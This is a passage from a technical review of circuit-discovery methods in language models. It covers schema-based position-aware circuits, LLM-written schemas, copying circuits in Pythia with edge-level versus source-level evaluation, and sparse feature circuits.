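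g<sub>S</sub>(e) = (1/|D|) Σ<sub>x∈D</sub> Σ<sub>e′∈f<sub>x</sub>(e)</sub> g<sub>x</sub>(e′).

Here g<sub>x</sub>(e′) is the PEAP score of one token-level edge. Haklay and colleagues then build an abstract circuit C<sub>S</sub> backwards from the logits, using the same greedy algorithm as before. To test it on a prompt, they expand it to

C<sub>x</sub> = ∪<sub>e∈C<sub>S</sub></sub> f<sub>x</sub>(e)

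and ablate every token-level edge outside C<sub>x</sub>. The faithfulness scores therefore describe the expanded circuit running in the real model. The abstract circuit can't be run by itself, because no model has a component that acts on a whole span at once.

### Expanding edges on one prompt

The table applies the first formula to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Abstract edge | Calculation | Token-level edges |
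|---|---|---|
| Value edge of one head from "to the store," to "gave a drink" | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Residual edge between two components within "to the store," | one per token | 4 |
| Value edge of one head within "to the store," | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 | 10 |
| Value edge of one head from "Mary" to the final "to" | 1 × 1 | 1 |

In the first row, every token of the earlier span can send a value to every token of the later one. A residual edge is an ordinary edge that carries one component's output to another's input at the same position. The four tokens in the span form sixteen pairs of positions, but the model has residual edges only for the four that pair a token with itself.

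The count of ten includes attention edges from a token to itself; without them, there would be six. Within a span, a head at the first token can read only that token, a head at the second can read two, and so on. One passage in Haklay and colleagues' paper mentions only subsequent positions, which suggests six, but their formal definition includes a head's own position. The published size of the Greater-Than graph supports the formal definition. On twelve tokens, the graph would have 423,588 edges with these self-edges and 418,404 without them, and the published figure has a misplaced comma but starts with 423.

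Each token-level edge belongs to exactly one abstract edge, so the sets in a circuit never overlap, and their sizes add up to the size of the expanded circuit. By comparison, a position-free circuit that includes a head keeps all 105 of that head's value edges on this prompt.

Expansion also preserves the circuit's connections. If an abstract edge joins two spans, every token in the later span receives an edge from the earlier span. A path through the abstract circuit therefore becomes at least one path through the model, if none of the path's spans is empty.

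### What happens within a span

An abstract edge expands to either all the links between the tokens in its spans or none of them. If the only useful link between the two actions runs from "store" to "drink", the edge still brings in the other eleven, and no setting of the algorithm can leave them out. Most of the tokens that matter in the hand-drawn circuit have their own spans in this schema, so its name movers can still read "Mary" without also reading "and". The loss of detail affects the two action phrases, where the hand-drawn circuit has no heads.

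Scores can still cancel within a span, because the second formula adds signed values. If one of the twelve value edges scores +6, another scores −5 and the other ten score zero, the abstract edge scores 1, and both strong edges will probably be left out. Scores can also cancel between prompts, because the formula averages the signed sums before the algorithm takes absolute values. PEAP avoids cancellation at the token level, but the schema brings some of it back, and the amount depends on which tokens share a span.

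Long spans also have an advantage in the ranking because the scores of their edges are summed. Twelve edges with a score of 0.5 each add up to 6, which ranks above a single edge with a score of 4. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which measures how much earlier sentences influence later ones, instead averages the scores for all pairs of tokens between two sentences. An average would give the twelve edges 0.5 and put the single edge first. The sum is better for circuits because the test ablates all twelve edges together. But the greedy algorithm counts the twelve edges as one step, so it ignores how much they enlarge the expanded circuit.

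The size of the expanded circuit varies from prompt to prompt. If the place name in action1 had one more token, the first three counts in the table would rise from 12 to 15, from 4 to 5, and from 10 to 15. Haklay and colleagues therefore plot faithfulness against the average size of the expanded circuit over all prompts.

### Letting a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand takes time and requires knowledge of both the task and the model under study. Haklay and colleagues automated the work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The procedure has five steps:

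1. Draw three groups of five prompts from the dataset and ask Claude for a schema for each group.
2. Show it all fifteen prompts and the three candidates, and ask for one unified schema.
3. Ask it to divide each of the fifteen prompts into the schema's spans. If a program detects an error, tell Claude what went wrong and let it try again, up to three times.
4. Accept the schema if it works on at least 80% of these prompts. Otherwise, start again.
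5. Ask Claude to apply the accepted schema to each prompt in the full dataset, one at a time.

Claude gets no worked examples because they might influence its choice of spans. The instructions require the final token to have its own span, because the metric is read from that token and the greedy search starts there.

One resulting schema has eight spans. In "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to", it puts "Jason and Crystal" into a single span called "Primary Subjects". This span is a poor choice for studying the task, though it is a sensible way to divide the sentence. The model has to choose between the two names, and a head that reads "Crystal" has the opposite effect on the logit difference from one that reads "Jason". For example, if a name mover's value edges to the last token had scores of −3 for "Crystal", +1 for "Jason" and 0 for "and", the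 abstract edge would get their sum, −2, and expand to all three edges. The circuit would then no longer show which name the head reads.

### The saliency mask

Claude sees only the text, so it can't know which tokens matter to the model under study. Haklay and colleagues give it a hint in the form of a mask that marks the influential tokens in each prompt. They first calculate a saliency score for each token,

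s(t) = ‖e<sub>t</sub> · ∇<sub>e<sub>t</sub></sub>M(x)‖,

which combines the token's embedding e<sub>t</sub> with the gradient of the metric M at that embedding. They turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 with a softmax, and mark a token if its share is larger than 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

Suppose four tokens have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 1. The softmax converts these to shares of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22. The threshold is 0.25, so only the first token is marked. The last token's score is above the average of 0.75, but its share falls below the threshold because the softmax gives disproportionate weight to the highest score.

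Claude is instructed to give a marked token its own span only if tokens in that role are marked in many prompts. In the five indirect-object prompts that Haklay and colleagues print, the mask marks every name, including the repeated one. It also marks "afterwards" in three prompts, "and" between the names in two, and the comma after "Then" in two. Claude's schema for these prompts has ten spans, including separate ones for the first name, "and", the second name and the repeated name. The comma has no span of its own, so under the instructions for punctuation it would join "Then".

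Haklay and colleagues also tried two other ways to find influential tokens. One patches each token's embedding in turn, and the other adds up attribution scores for all the nodes at each position. Both led to similar schemas but need replacement activations from other text, so the researchers kept the simpler gradient method.

### Validity and correctness

Haklay and colleagues used two measures, validity and correctness, to check how well Claude applied its schemas. An application is valid if all the spans appear in the right order, with no extra ones, and each token belongs to exactly one span. A program can check validity. Correctness is the share of spans on which Claude agrees with a person who applied the same schema to each template.

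An empty span counts as valid only after several attempts to fill it have failed. If a span is empty on a prompt, any abstract edge that starts or ends in it expands to no edges on that prompt, so any path through the span disappears.

| Model and dataset | Valid, no mask | Correct, no mask | Valid, with mask | Correct, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IO named first | 92.4% | 88.3% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
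| GPT-2 small, subject named first | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, IO named first | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, subject named first | 95.1% | 81.5% | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias I | 98.5% | 89.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias II | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |

The table overstates the procedure's reliability. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each row and method, and say they chose the run with the highest validity. They count a run as successful if at least 90% of the applications are valid. By that standard, 14 of the 42 runs failed, including one in which only 48.1% were valid. Every combination of row and method had at least one successful run, so repeating the procedure solves the problem, though it takes more compute. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, which they tried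 in place of Claude, didn't reach the required validity.

Invalid applications are easy to remove, but incorrect ones stay in the data because only a person can find them. In the worst row, Claude and the person disagreed on almost a fifth of the spans. Incorrect applications put scores into the wrong abstract edges, which should make the circuits worse.

The mask doesn't consistently improve correctness, which rises in three rows and falls in three when Greater-Than is excluded. If circuits found with masks are more faithful, this is probably because the spans are better chosen, since Claude doesn't assign tokens to them more accurately.

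### Faithfulness on the indirect-object task

The indirect-object experiment compares circuits built with a human schema, Claude's schema with the mask, Claude's schema without the mask, and no positions. As in the Greater-Than test, Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. When the indirect object comes first, GPT-2 small gets 92.5% of the prompts right and Llama-3-8B gets 71.7%. The counterfactual prompts have the same structure but three unrelated names. The main measure is hard faithfulness (agreement on the next token).

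In both models, circuits found with any of the three kinds of schema reach high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-free circuits do. The results are curves without exact values for particular sizes, so the schemas can be compared only roughly.

In GPT-2 small, circuits from the masked schema closely match those from the human one. Circuits from the unmasked schema are less faithful in some runs, but the gap is small in others. The gap is also much smaller for soft faithfulness, which compares logit differences, than for hard faithfulness. So the choice of schema seems to affect the average logit difference less than it affects whether the circuit's top prediction is right.

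In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human schema in the main run. Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema based on knowledge of GPT-2 small may not suit a larger model. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because they found no significant difference between the three schemas across all the runs.

All the schema-based circuits benefit from the way edges are counted, as PEAP did in the earlier Greater-Than test. The experiment also doesn't measure how much merging tokens into spans reduces faithfulness. Haklay and colleagues could have tested this by comparing a schema circuit with one that keeps every position separate, using prompts from a single template so that they line up token for token.

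Their Greater-Than results come close to such a check. The human schema for that task has twelve spans for twelve tokens, so it merges no tokens. Claude's masked schema also separates the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, and its circuits are about as faithful as those from the human schema. The unmasked schema puts all four digits in one span, and its circuits are less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones.

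The counterfactual prompts may explain why the small circuits are weaker. They change "1741" to "1701", so the token "17" and everything the model computes there stay the same. A value edge from "17" to the last token therefore has a score of exactly zero, and ablating it changes nothing. If "17" and "41" are merged into one span, a circuit that includes the edge from "41" must also include this one, which doubles the number of edges for the same effect. This doesn't explain why the unmasked schema does better at larger sizes.

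### WinoBias

WinoBias, a 2018 benchmark, tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. Haklay and colleagues adapted it into prompts such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor", but a model that associates "she" with nurses may output "nurse". On prompts of this type, Llama-3-8B gives the right answer 34.5% of the time and the biased one 64.8%. When the stereotype supports the right answer, the model is right 81.6% of the time.

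The experiment uses only prompts on which the model gives the biased answer, because the aim is to find the components responsible for the bias. The human schema divides each prompt into thirteen spans. Each profession is grouped with its article, so "The doctor" is a single span. Another span is "had too many of them". A value edge between these two spans expands to ten token-level edges.

Choosing a counterfactual is harder here than in the indirect-object task. Changing "she" to "he", for example, would reveal only the components that depend on the pronoun's gender. Haklay and colleagues therefore replace ablated activations with averages over sixteen prompts, which cover both pronouns in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases. They expect this to reveal more of the circuit that connects the pronoun to a profession.

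Position-free circuits again need many more edges than the others to match the model. Haklay and colleagues report that the mask consistently improves faithfulness and brings Claude's schema close to the human one, but they find it hard to tell from the shape of the curves which method is best. Circuits from the human schema tend to agree with the model most often. Their curves look like the others shifted towards smaller sizes, so these circuits seem to include the important edges earlier.

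The metric is the logit of the right profession minus that of the wrong one, which is negative for the full model on these prompts. If it is −2 for the model and +1 for a circuit, soft faithfulness is −0.5. Unexpectedly, soft faithfulness drops sharply below zero in all the runs for small circuits, which often give the right answer even though the full model doesn't. It rises as the circuits grow and start giving the biased answer. The effect is stronger in circuits that distinguish positions.

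Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, and that the balance between them changes as the circuit grows. The greedy algorithm could produce this change by itself, because it ranks edges by absolute score. If the strongest edges favour the right answer and many weaker ones favour the biased answer, small circuits will give the right answer and large ones the biased answer.

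The experiment doesn't establish that the model works out the right answer and that a bias then overrides it. It uses separate datasets for prompts whose right answer comes first and prompts whose right answer comes second. Within each dataset, the right answer is always in the same place and is always the profession stereotyped as male. A small circuit could therefore look correct just by favouring the first profession, or the one stereotyped as male, without using the rest of the sentence. Running each circuit on the other dataset would show whether it depends on the order of the professions, and running it on prompts with the stereotypes reversed would show whether it depends on the stereotype.

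These circuits fail to reproduce the model even when they answer correctly. A test that measured only accuracy would rank them above larger circuits that match the model's behaviour.

### Fixed order and the choice of spans

The spans must appear in the same order on every prompt, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "When Mary and John", a head at "John" can attend to "Mary", so the graph has an edge from IO to S1. In "When John and Mary", the edge runs from S1 to IO. Haklay and colleagues call the two orders ABBA and BABA, after the sequence of names in the full prompt, and find a separate circuit for each.

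A schema could cover both orders by putting the two names into one span, as "Primary Subjects" does. But Haklay and colleagues point out that this mixes the signals from both names. So researchers have to choose between a circuit that applies to all the prompts and one that can distinguish the two possible answers.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to keep the orders apart. It compares typical circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small. Name mover 9.9 has the same general role in both circuits, but it receives different signals in each, some pointing in partly opposite directions. Different heads can also carry similar signals, as when a signal at head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matches one at head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Averaging the two sets of prompts could therefore mix different signals in one head and split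 similar signals between two heads.

Rai and colleagues' objection to averaging over a dataset applies here too. A schema aligns words by role, but the model may still process prompts differently.

There is also no standard for what makes a good schema. Haklay and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance which schemas will give small, faithful circuits, or whether people tend to design the best ones. They mainly compare against the human schema, but another schema could match it while both miss the same distinction.

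Claude may also have seen published work on the indirect-object task, which was already well known. Later research co-written by Tal Haklay raises this concern about automated interpretability in general. It compared explanations from a system based on language models with expert explanations for six published circuit-analysis tasks. The system seemed competitive, but the researchers warn that such systems may rely on memorized findings or informed guesses, and that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete. They propose a test that doesn't require an expert's answer, which is to check whether components that supposedly play the same role can replace each other in the model. A similar test for schemas could check whether tokens in one span play the same role.

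### Other ways to line up prompts

Some later studies align prompts by role without using Haklay and colleagues' method. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt. Each example has an input, a separator and an output, and these positions are the circuit's nodes. To ablate an edge from position A to position B, the researchers replace A's keys and values with those from a corrupted prompt, but only for B's attention to A.

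The simplest circuit they considered has edges from each example's input to its output, from these outputs to the last separator, and from the new input to that separator. This graph keeps positions separate but merges layers, the opposite of an ordinary component graph. Expanding one of its edges restores the connection in every layer, so the circuit can show that information may travel from one example to another, but not which heads carry it. The researchers describe such circuits as upper bounds on the flow of information. The roles also follow a fixed order, which suits examples in a standard format but not sentences whose parts can appear in different orders.

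*Circuit-Diff* (2026) allows the order to change, but ignores positions to do so. It expresses one fact in several phrasings and looks for features that respond consistently. Because the features' positions differ between phrasings, it sums each feature's scores over all the tokens of a prompt. It discards any feature whose direction of change differs between prompts, so that opposite effects on different phrasings don't cancel unnoticed. However, effects on different tokens of the same prompt can still cancel when the method calculates the direction.

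It then combines a feature's scores from m prompts, Φ(p), with a power mean,

((1/m) Σ<sub>p</sub> Φ(p)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The choice of ρ determines whether the ranking favours features that score steadily across prompts or those that score highly on a few. If one feature scores 2 on both of two prompts, and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the other, an ordinary average gives both a score of 2. The steady feature still gets 2 with ρ = ½ or ρ = 2, but the other gets 1 with ρ = ½ and about 2.8 with ρ = 2. Researchers could also use this kind of average in place of the plain one in Haklay and colleagues' second formula, after taking absolute values, to see whether an abstract edge matters on most prompts or only on a few.

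None of these methods keeps individual positions while letting the labelled spans change order. Bayat Makou and colleagues still listed position-aware discovery as future work in 2026, although they calculated separate scores for each position to check their position-free circuits.

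## Copying circuits in Pythia tested by edge and by component

A schema merges neighbouring tokens before the search for a circuit begins. Merging can also happen later, when researchers test the finished circuit by component instead of by edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this later merging can raise a circuit's score. They mainly investigated whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words.

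### The copying task and the 75 circuits

The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt has five source tokens, a target, ten distractors and the five source tokens again. The correct next token is the target. A shortened version is "river stone maple cloud river stone", which should continue with "maple". The tokens are random lowercase words, so their meaning doesn't help predict the target. The counterfactual prompt replaces the second copy of the source tokens with five other random words, which removes the repetition.

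The models come from Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each token occurs in it. They divided the tokens into four frequency bands, each with an upper limit about 3.5 times its lower limit. The low band runs from 1.3 to 4.5 occurrences per million tokens, and the very high band from 54 to 186. Every band has 703 tokens with the same distribution of word lengths, and all the words in a prompt come from one band. A control condition draws words from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

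They ran ACDC, the greedy edge-cutting algorithm, with one threshold per model, chosen on the control prompts. They tested five models under five conditions, with three fresh sets of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits. The table shows averages over all conditions.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges in the circuit | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 409 | 49.4% | 41.7% |
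| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,407 | 95.9% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 915 | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 97.9% | 87.9% |

Pythia-160M has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small but only about a third as many edges, mostly because its graph gives each head one input instead of separate query, key and value inputs. When the researchers ablated a circuit's edges and kept all the others, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest.

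The circuits differed by band. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more edges on average than two from different bands, but the gap was small. In Pythia-1.4B, the edge overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words also tended to be larger.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Let z<sub>u</sub> be the output of component u on the clean prompt, z′<sub>u</sub> its output on the counterfactual prompt, E the set of all edges and C the selected edges. In edge-level evaluation, component v receives from u

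- z<sub>u</sub> if (u, v) ∈ C,
- z′<sub>u</sub> otherwise.

Source-level evaluation first collects every component that sends at least one selected edge, V<sub>C</sub> = {u : (u, v) ∈ C for some v}. Component v then receives

- z<sub>u</sub> if u ∈ V<sub>C</sub>,
- z′<sub>u</sub> otherwise.

The second rule ignores the receiver. Suppose head A sends its output to six later components, B to G, and the search selects only the edge to B.

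| Edges from A | Selected | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| To C, D, E, F and G | No | Counterfactual | Clean |

The source-level test keeps all six edges, so it is in effect an edge-level test of a larger circuit, C⁺ = {(u, v) ∈ E : u ∈ V<sub>C</sub>}. In a real model, C⁺ can add many more edges. A first-layer head in Pythia-160M feeds thirteen components in each of the eleven later layers, plus the logits, so selecting one of its edges adds the other 143.

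Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on what they call the universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B.

| Model | Full circuit, edge level | Universal core, edge level | Rise in the core's accuracy at source level |
|---|---|---|---|
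| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 22 points |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 22–37 points |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 22–48 points |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 22–57 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 85 points |

The ranges for the middle three models are bounds calculated from the smallest rise in any model, 22 points, and the highest source-level accuracy, 99%.

The 85-point rise applies to the core. The full circuit already reaches 87.9% at edge level, so it could gain only about 12 points. The core of Pythia-1.4B lacks edges that the task needs, and source-level evaluation puts enough of them back to make it look almost complete. A high source-level score therefore shows that a circuit includes useful senders, but its list of edges may still be badly incomplete.

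### Transfer between frequency bands

The researchers tested each circuit on the other bands to find out whether the structural differences matter. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands were 92.1% accurate on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on the lower ones. This gap may reflect circuit size rather than specialisation, because the lower-band circuits are larger and tend to contain the edges that the higher-band circuits use.

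A second test starts from the universal core, adds a band's other edges and measures the gain in accuracy on each band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band that supplied the edges. It was 81% in Pythia-70M and 93–97% in the larger models, and would be close to zero if the edges worked only for their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges added 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges added one point.

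Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band, but the test seems to have added every edge in that band's circuit outside the universal core, including many that other bands' circuits share. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The shared edges make the high transfer less surprising, although the transfer is still evidence against a separate mechanism for each band.

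In the models above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. This can happen if two edges, p and q, do the same job and each circuit keeps only one of them. If three circuits keep p and two keep q, the universal core fails because it contains neither edge, but the three-out-of-five rule includes p. However the five circuits split, one of the two edges always appears in at least three of them.

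A circuit's own band still had a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it mainly to resample ablation, because it disappears with zero ablation. However, zero ablation leaves the three largest models barely able to do the task, so there is little accuracy left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger, at 4.8–6.9 points, but not significant. These results don't rule out a slight specialisation.

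### Swapping activations between bands

Another test uses the full model instead of the circuits. The researchers took two prompts with different answers, copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of different bands. On average, this success rate differed by at most 0.4 points from the rate when both prompts came from the same band.

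This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the layer where the swap worked best. In Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, that was the last layer. The logits come directly from the residual stream at that point, so copying it has to produce the other prompt's answer, regardless of the bands. In Pythia-1B and 1.4B, two layers follow the swap, so the result shows that later layers can use an answer from either band, but the model could have reached that answer by different routes.

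Word frequency does affect when the answer appears. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled later for rare words in all five models. This also happened in the full models, so the circuit search didn't cause the delay.

### Subject-verb agreement and a control with two rules

The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. The counterfactual prompt changes "curtains" to "curtain". The main comparison used three frequency bands with matched word lengths.

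This produced another 75 circuits, which kept an average of 89.5–93.8% of the model's accuracy, depending on the model. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while edges common to all five conditions recovered much less. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, for a circuit's own band.

Some of the copying results didn't carry over. The circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the higher-band circuits transferred better than the lower-band ones. This supports the view that circuit size caused the earlier asymmetry. The researchers didn't repeat the source-level comparison, so their measurement of inflation comes from the copying task alone.

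High transfer is informative only if the tests can also produce low transfer. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that came next. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

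Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These models therefore used different components for the two rules, and the researchers searched for circuits only in these six.

| Comparison | Same rule, different prompts | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
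| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy after transfer | 99.9% of the original | 57.7% |

The score compares the right answer with the answer under the other rule, so guessing would give about 50%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, which means the extra edges for one rule didn't help with the other. The pipeline can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. The control doesn't show whether the pipeline would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a pretrained model.

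### Why a faithful circuit need not be the only one

Bayat Makou and colleagues call their main result phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised but work almost equally well on every band. Even circuits from the same band varied widely. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three circuits for its band. When the researchers tested a circuit on another set of prompts from the same band, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original in every model.

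Redundancy can explain this. Suppose edges p and q carry the same information to a head, which needs only one of them. ACDC tests p first, with the threshold of 0.00158 that the researchers used for Pythia-1B. On one set of prompts, cutting p increases the KL divergence by 0.0015, so ACDC removes p and later has to keep q. On another set, the increase is 0.0017, so ACDC keeps p and can then remove q. The two circuits perform the same task but contain different edges because the increases differed by 0.0002.

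If this is the reason, the edges that vary should be borderline choices. To check, the researchers ranked all the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, and divided each edge's rank by the size of the ACDC circuit. A value above 1 means EAP-IG would leave the edge out of a circuit of that size. The median was 0.39–0.50 for edges found in all five conditions and 1.1–3.3 for those found in only one, as expected.

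ACDC and EAP-IG also choose different edges, with an overlap of 0.28–0.60, but here their circuits aren't equally faithful. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recover only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy when they are the same size as ACDC's. EAP-IG's highest-scoring edges don't always connect. Two different edge lists are therefore evidence of alternative circuits only if both pass the faithfulness test.

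*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes this condition part of its definition. A model shows circuit non-uniqueness on a dataset if two different circuits both match its performance within a tolerance ε, and strong non-uniqueness if they also share few edges. The paper also says that a circuit faithful on a dataset is faithful on any subset of it. This holds if every prompt must meet the tolerance, but not if the score is averaged over prompts, as Miller and colleagues' results for the indirect-object circuit show.

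*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives similar evidence from other kinds of model. It cites research on small networks where every candidate explanation could be listed, and several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour. It also tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

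The cause of the variation is harder to establish. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results show that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can be faithful. They don't claim to have shown that the model itself contains several independent pathways. Showing that would require ablating different circuits together.

The same uncertainty applies to an expanded circuit. Replacing p with q at every position, or dropping copies of an edge that have no effect, gives a different token-level graph that may be just as faithful. A successful test shows that one set of token-level edges is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may normally use others as well.

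### Attribution at each position

The Pythia circuits keep each selected edge at every token position, which could hide a real difference between bands. If the same edge mattered at different positions for rare and common words, a circuit from one band would still include that edge at the positions that matter for the other, so it would transfer well.

To look for such differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues recomputed the EAP-IG scores separately for each edge at each position, for all 75 combinations of model, condition and prompt set. With the marker at the start, a prompt has 22 tokens. The first 17 are identical in the clean and counterfactual versions, so their scores are exactly zero. The other five are the repeated source tokens, and between 64% and 74% of the total attribution falls on the last one, where the model makes its prediction.

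The researchers then compared pairs of circuits by calculating how each shared edge's attribution is spread over the five positions, giving more weight to edges with more attribution. Suppose an edge has shares of 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 70% in one band, and 2%, 3%, 5%, 25% and 65% in another. The cosine similarity of these profiles is 0.996, and the total variation, or the share of attribution that moved, is 5%. The table gives the measured averages.

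| Model | Cosine, same band | Cosine, different bands | Share moved, same band | Share moved, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.978 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.990 | 0.987 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.993 | 0.988 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.995 | 0.989 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Changing the band moves only one or two percentage points more of the attribution than changing the prompts does. But the difference is statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.0011), so the bands use shared edges at slightly different positions.

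The overall difference between bands can come partly from the choice of edges and partly from their positions. Comparing the bands twice, once with separate scores for each position and once with each edge's scores added up, may not show how much comes from each. Any extra difference in the first comparison may not be due to the positions alone, because scores with opposite signs cancel in the sum, as this invented example shows.

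| Edge | Band 1, two positions | Band 1, sum | Band 2, two positions | Band 2, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5, −4 | 1 | +5, −3 | 2 |
| Second | +3, 0 | 3 | +3, 0 | 3 |

The cosine similarity between the bands is 0.992 with separate positions and 0.965 with the sums. Subtracting one from the other would give the positions a negative effect, which makes no sense. A small change at one position doubled the first edge's total, so the sums reflect positions as well as edges. In the Pythia data, 7–13% of the attribution cancels in the sums. The similarity between bands was 0.949–0.982 with separate positions and 0.948–0.987 with sums, and the researchers report both without trying to break down the difference.

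They also don't claim that the bands are specialised by position. Attribution only estimates the effect of an ablation, and they didn't build circuits with separate choices for each position or test whether such circuits transfer. For the three largest models, the check also used more prompts than the ACDC search, so the two analyses don't cover exactly the same data.

The check also can't detect differences in the first part of the prompt, where both versions contain the same tokens. In that part, previous token heads mark the target for the induction heads, so rare and common words could differ at this step without affecting the ACDC circuits or the position scores.

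## Feature circuits summed over token positions

Attention heads and MLP blocks are hard to interpret because one component can do several unrelated jobs. Feature circuits use smaller units with narrower roles, but each feature still has a separate copy at every token. Most methods sum the scores of these copies, and how much detail this hides depends on whether they do it before or after the search for the circuit.

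### Sparse autoencoders and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained one for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream in Pythia-70M. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The autoencoder splits an activation x into

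x = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x)v<sub>i</sub> + b + ε(x).

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the dictionary fails to reproduce. The training objective penalises large activations, which keeps the number of features active at any one token small, averaging from 3 to 215 depending on the part of the model. Human raters, mostly machine learning researchers, gave random features an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 32.6 for random neurons.

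Marks and colleagues treat ε(x) as an extra node, called an error node, wherever they apply an autoencoder. With these nodes, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original does. The errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. But an error node holds a whole vector, which may combine many features that the autoencoder missed, so including it makes a circuit more accurate without showing which features are responsible.

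### Scoring features and edges

Marks and colleagues estimate a feature's effect on the metric m with EAP's first-order formula, applied to the feature's activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts:

(f′<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>) ∂m/∂f<sub>i</sub>.

This estimate is too small for the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they calculate the gradient at ten points between the two activations, much like the version of EAP-IG that blends activations. If there is no counterfactual prompt, they estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero.

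An edge score has one more factor. For an edge from feature u to feature d, it is

(u′ − u) × ∂d/∂u × ∂m/∂d.

If u falls by 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.6 to the metric, the score is −0.6. Some of the effect of an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers passes through the attention and MLP features in between, so Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice.

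If every prompt follows one template, the circuit has a separate node for each feature at each position, and the node's score is its average effect over the prompts. In free text, position numbers have no shared meaning across prompts, so a feature's score is the sum of its effects over all the tokens of a prompt, averaged over prompts. The resulting circuit includes each feature only once.

### Subject-verb agreement

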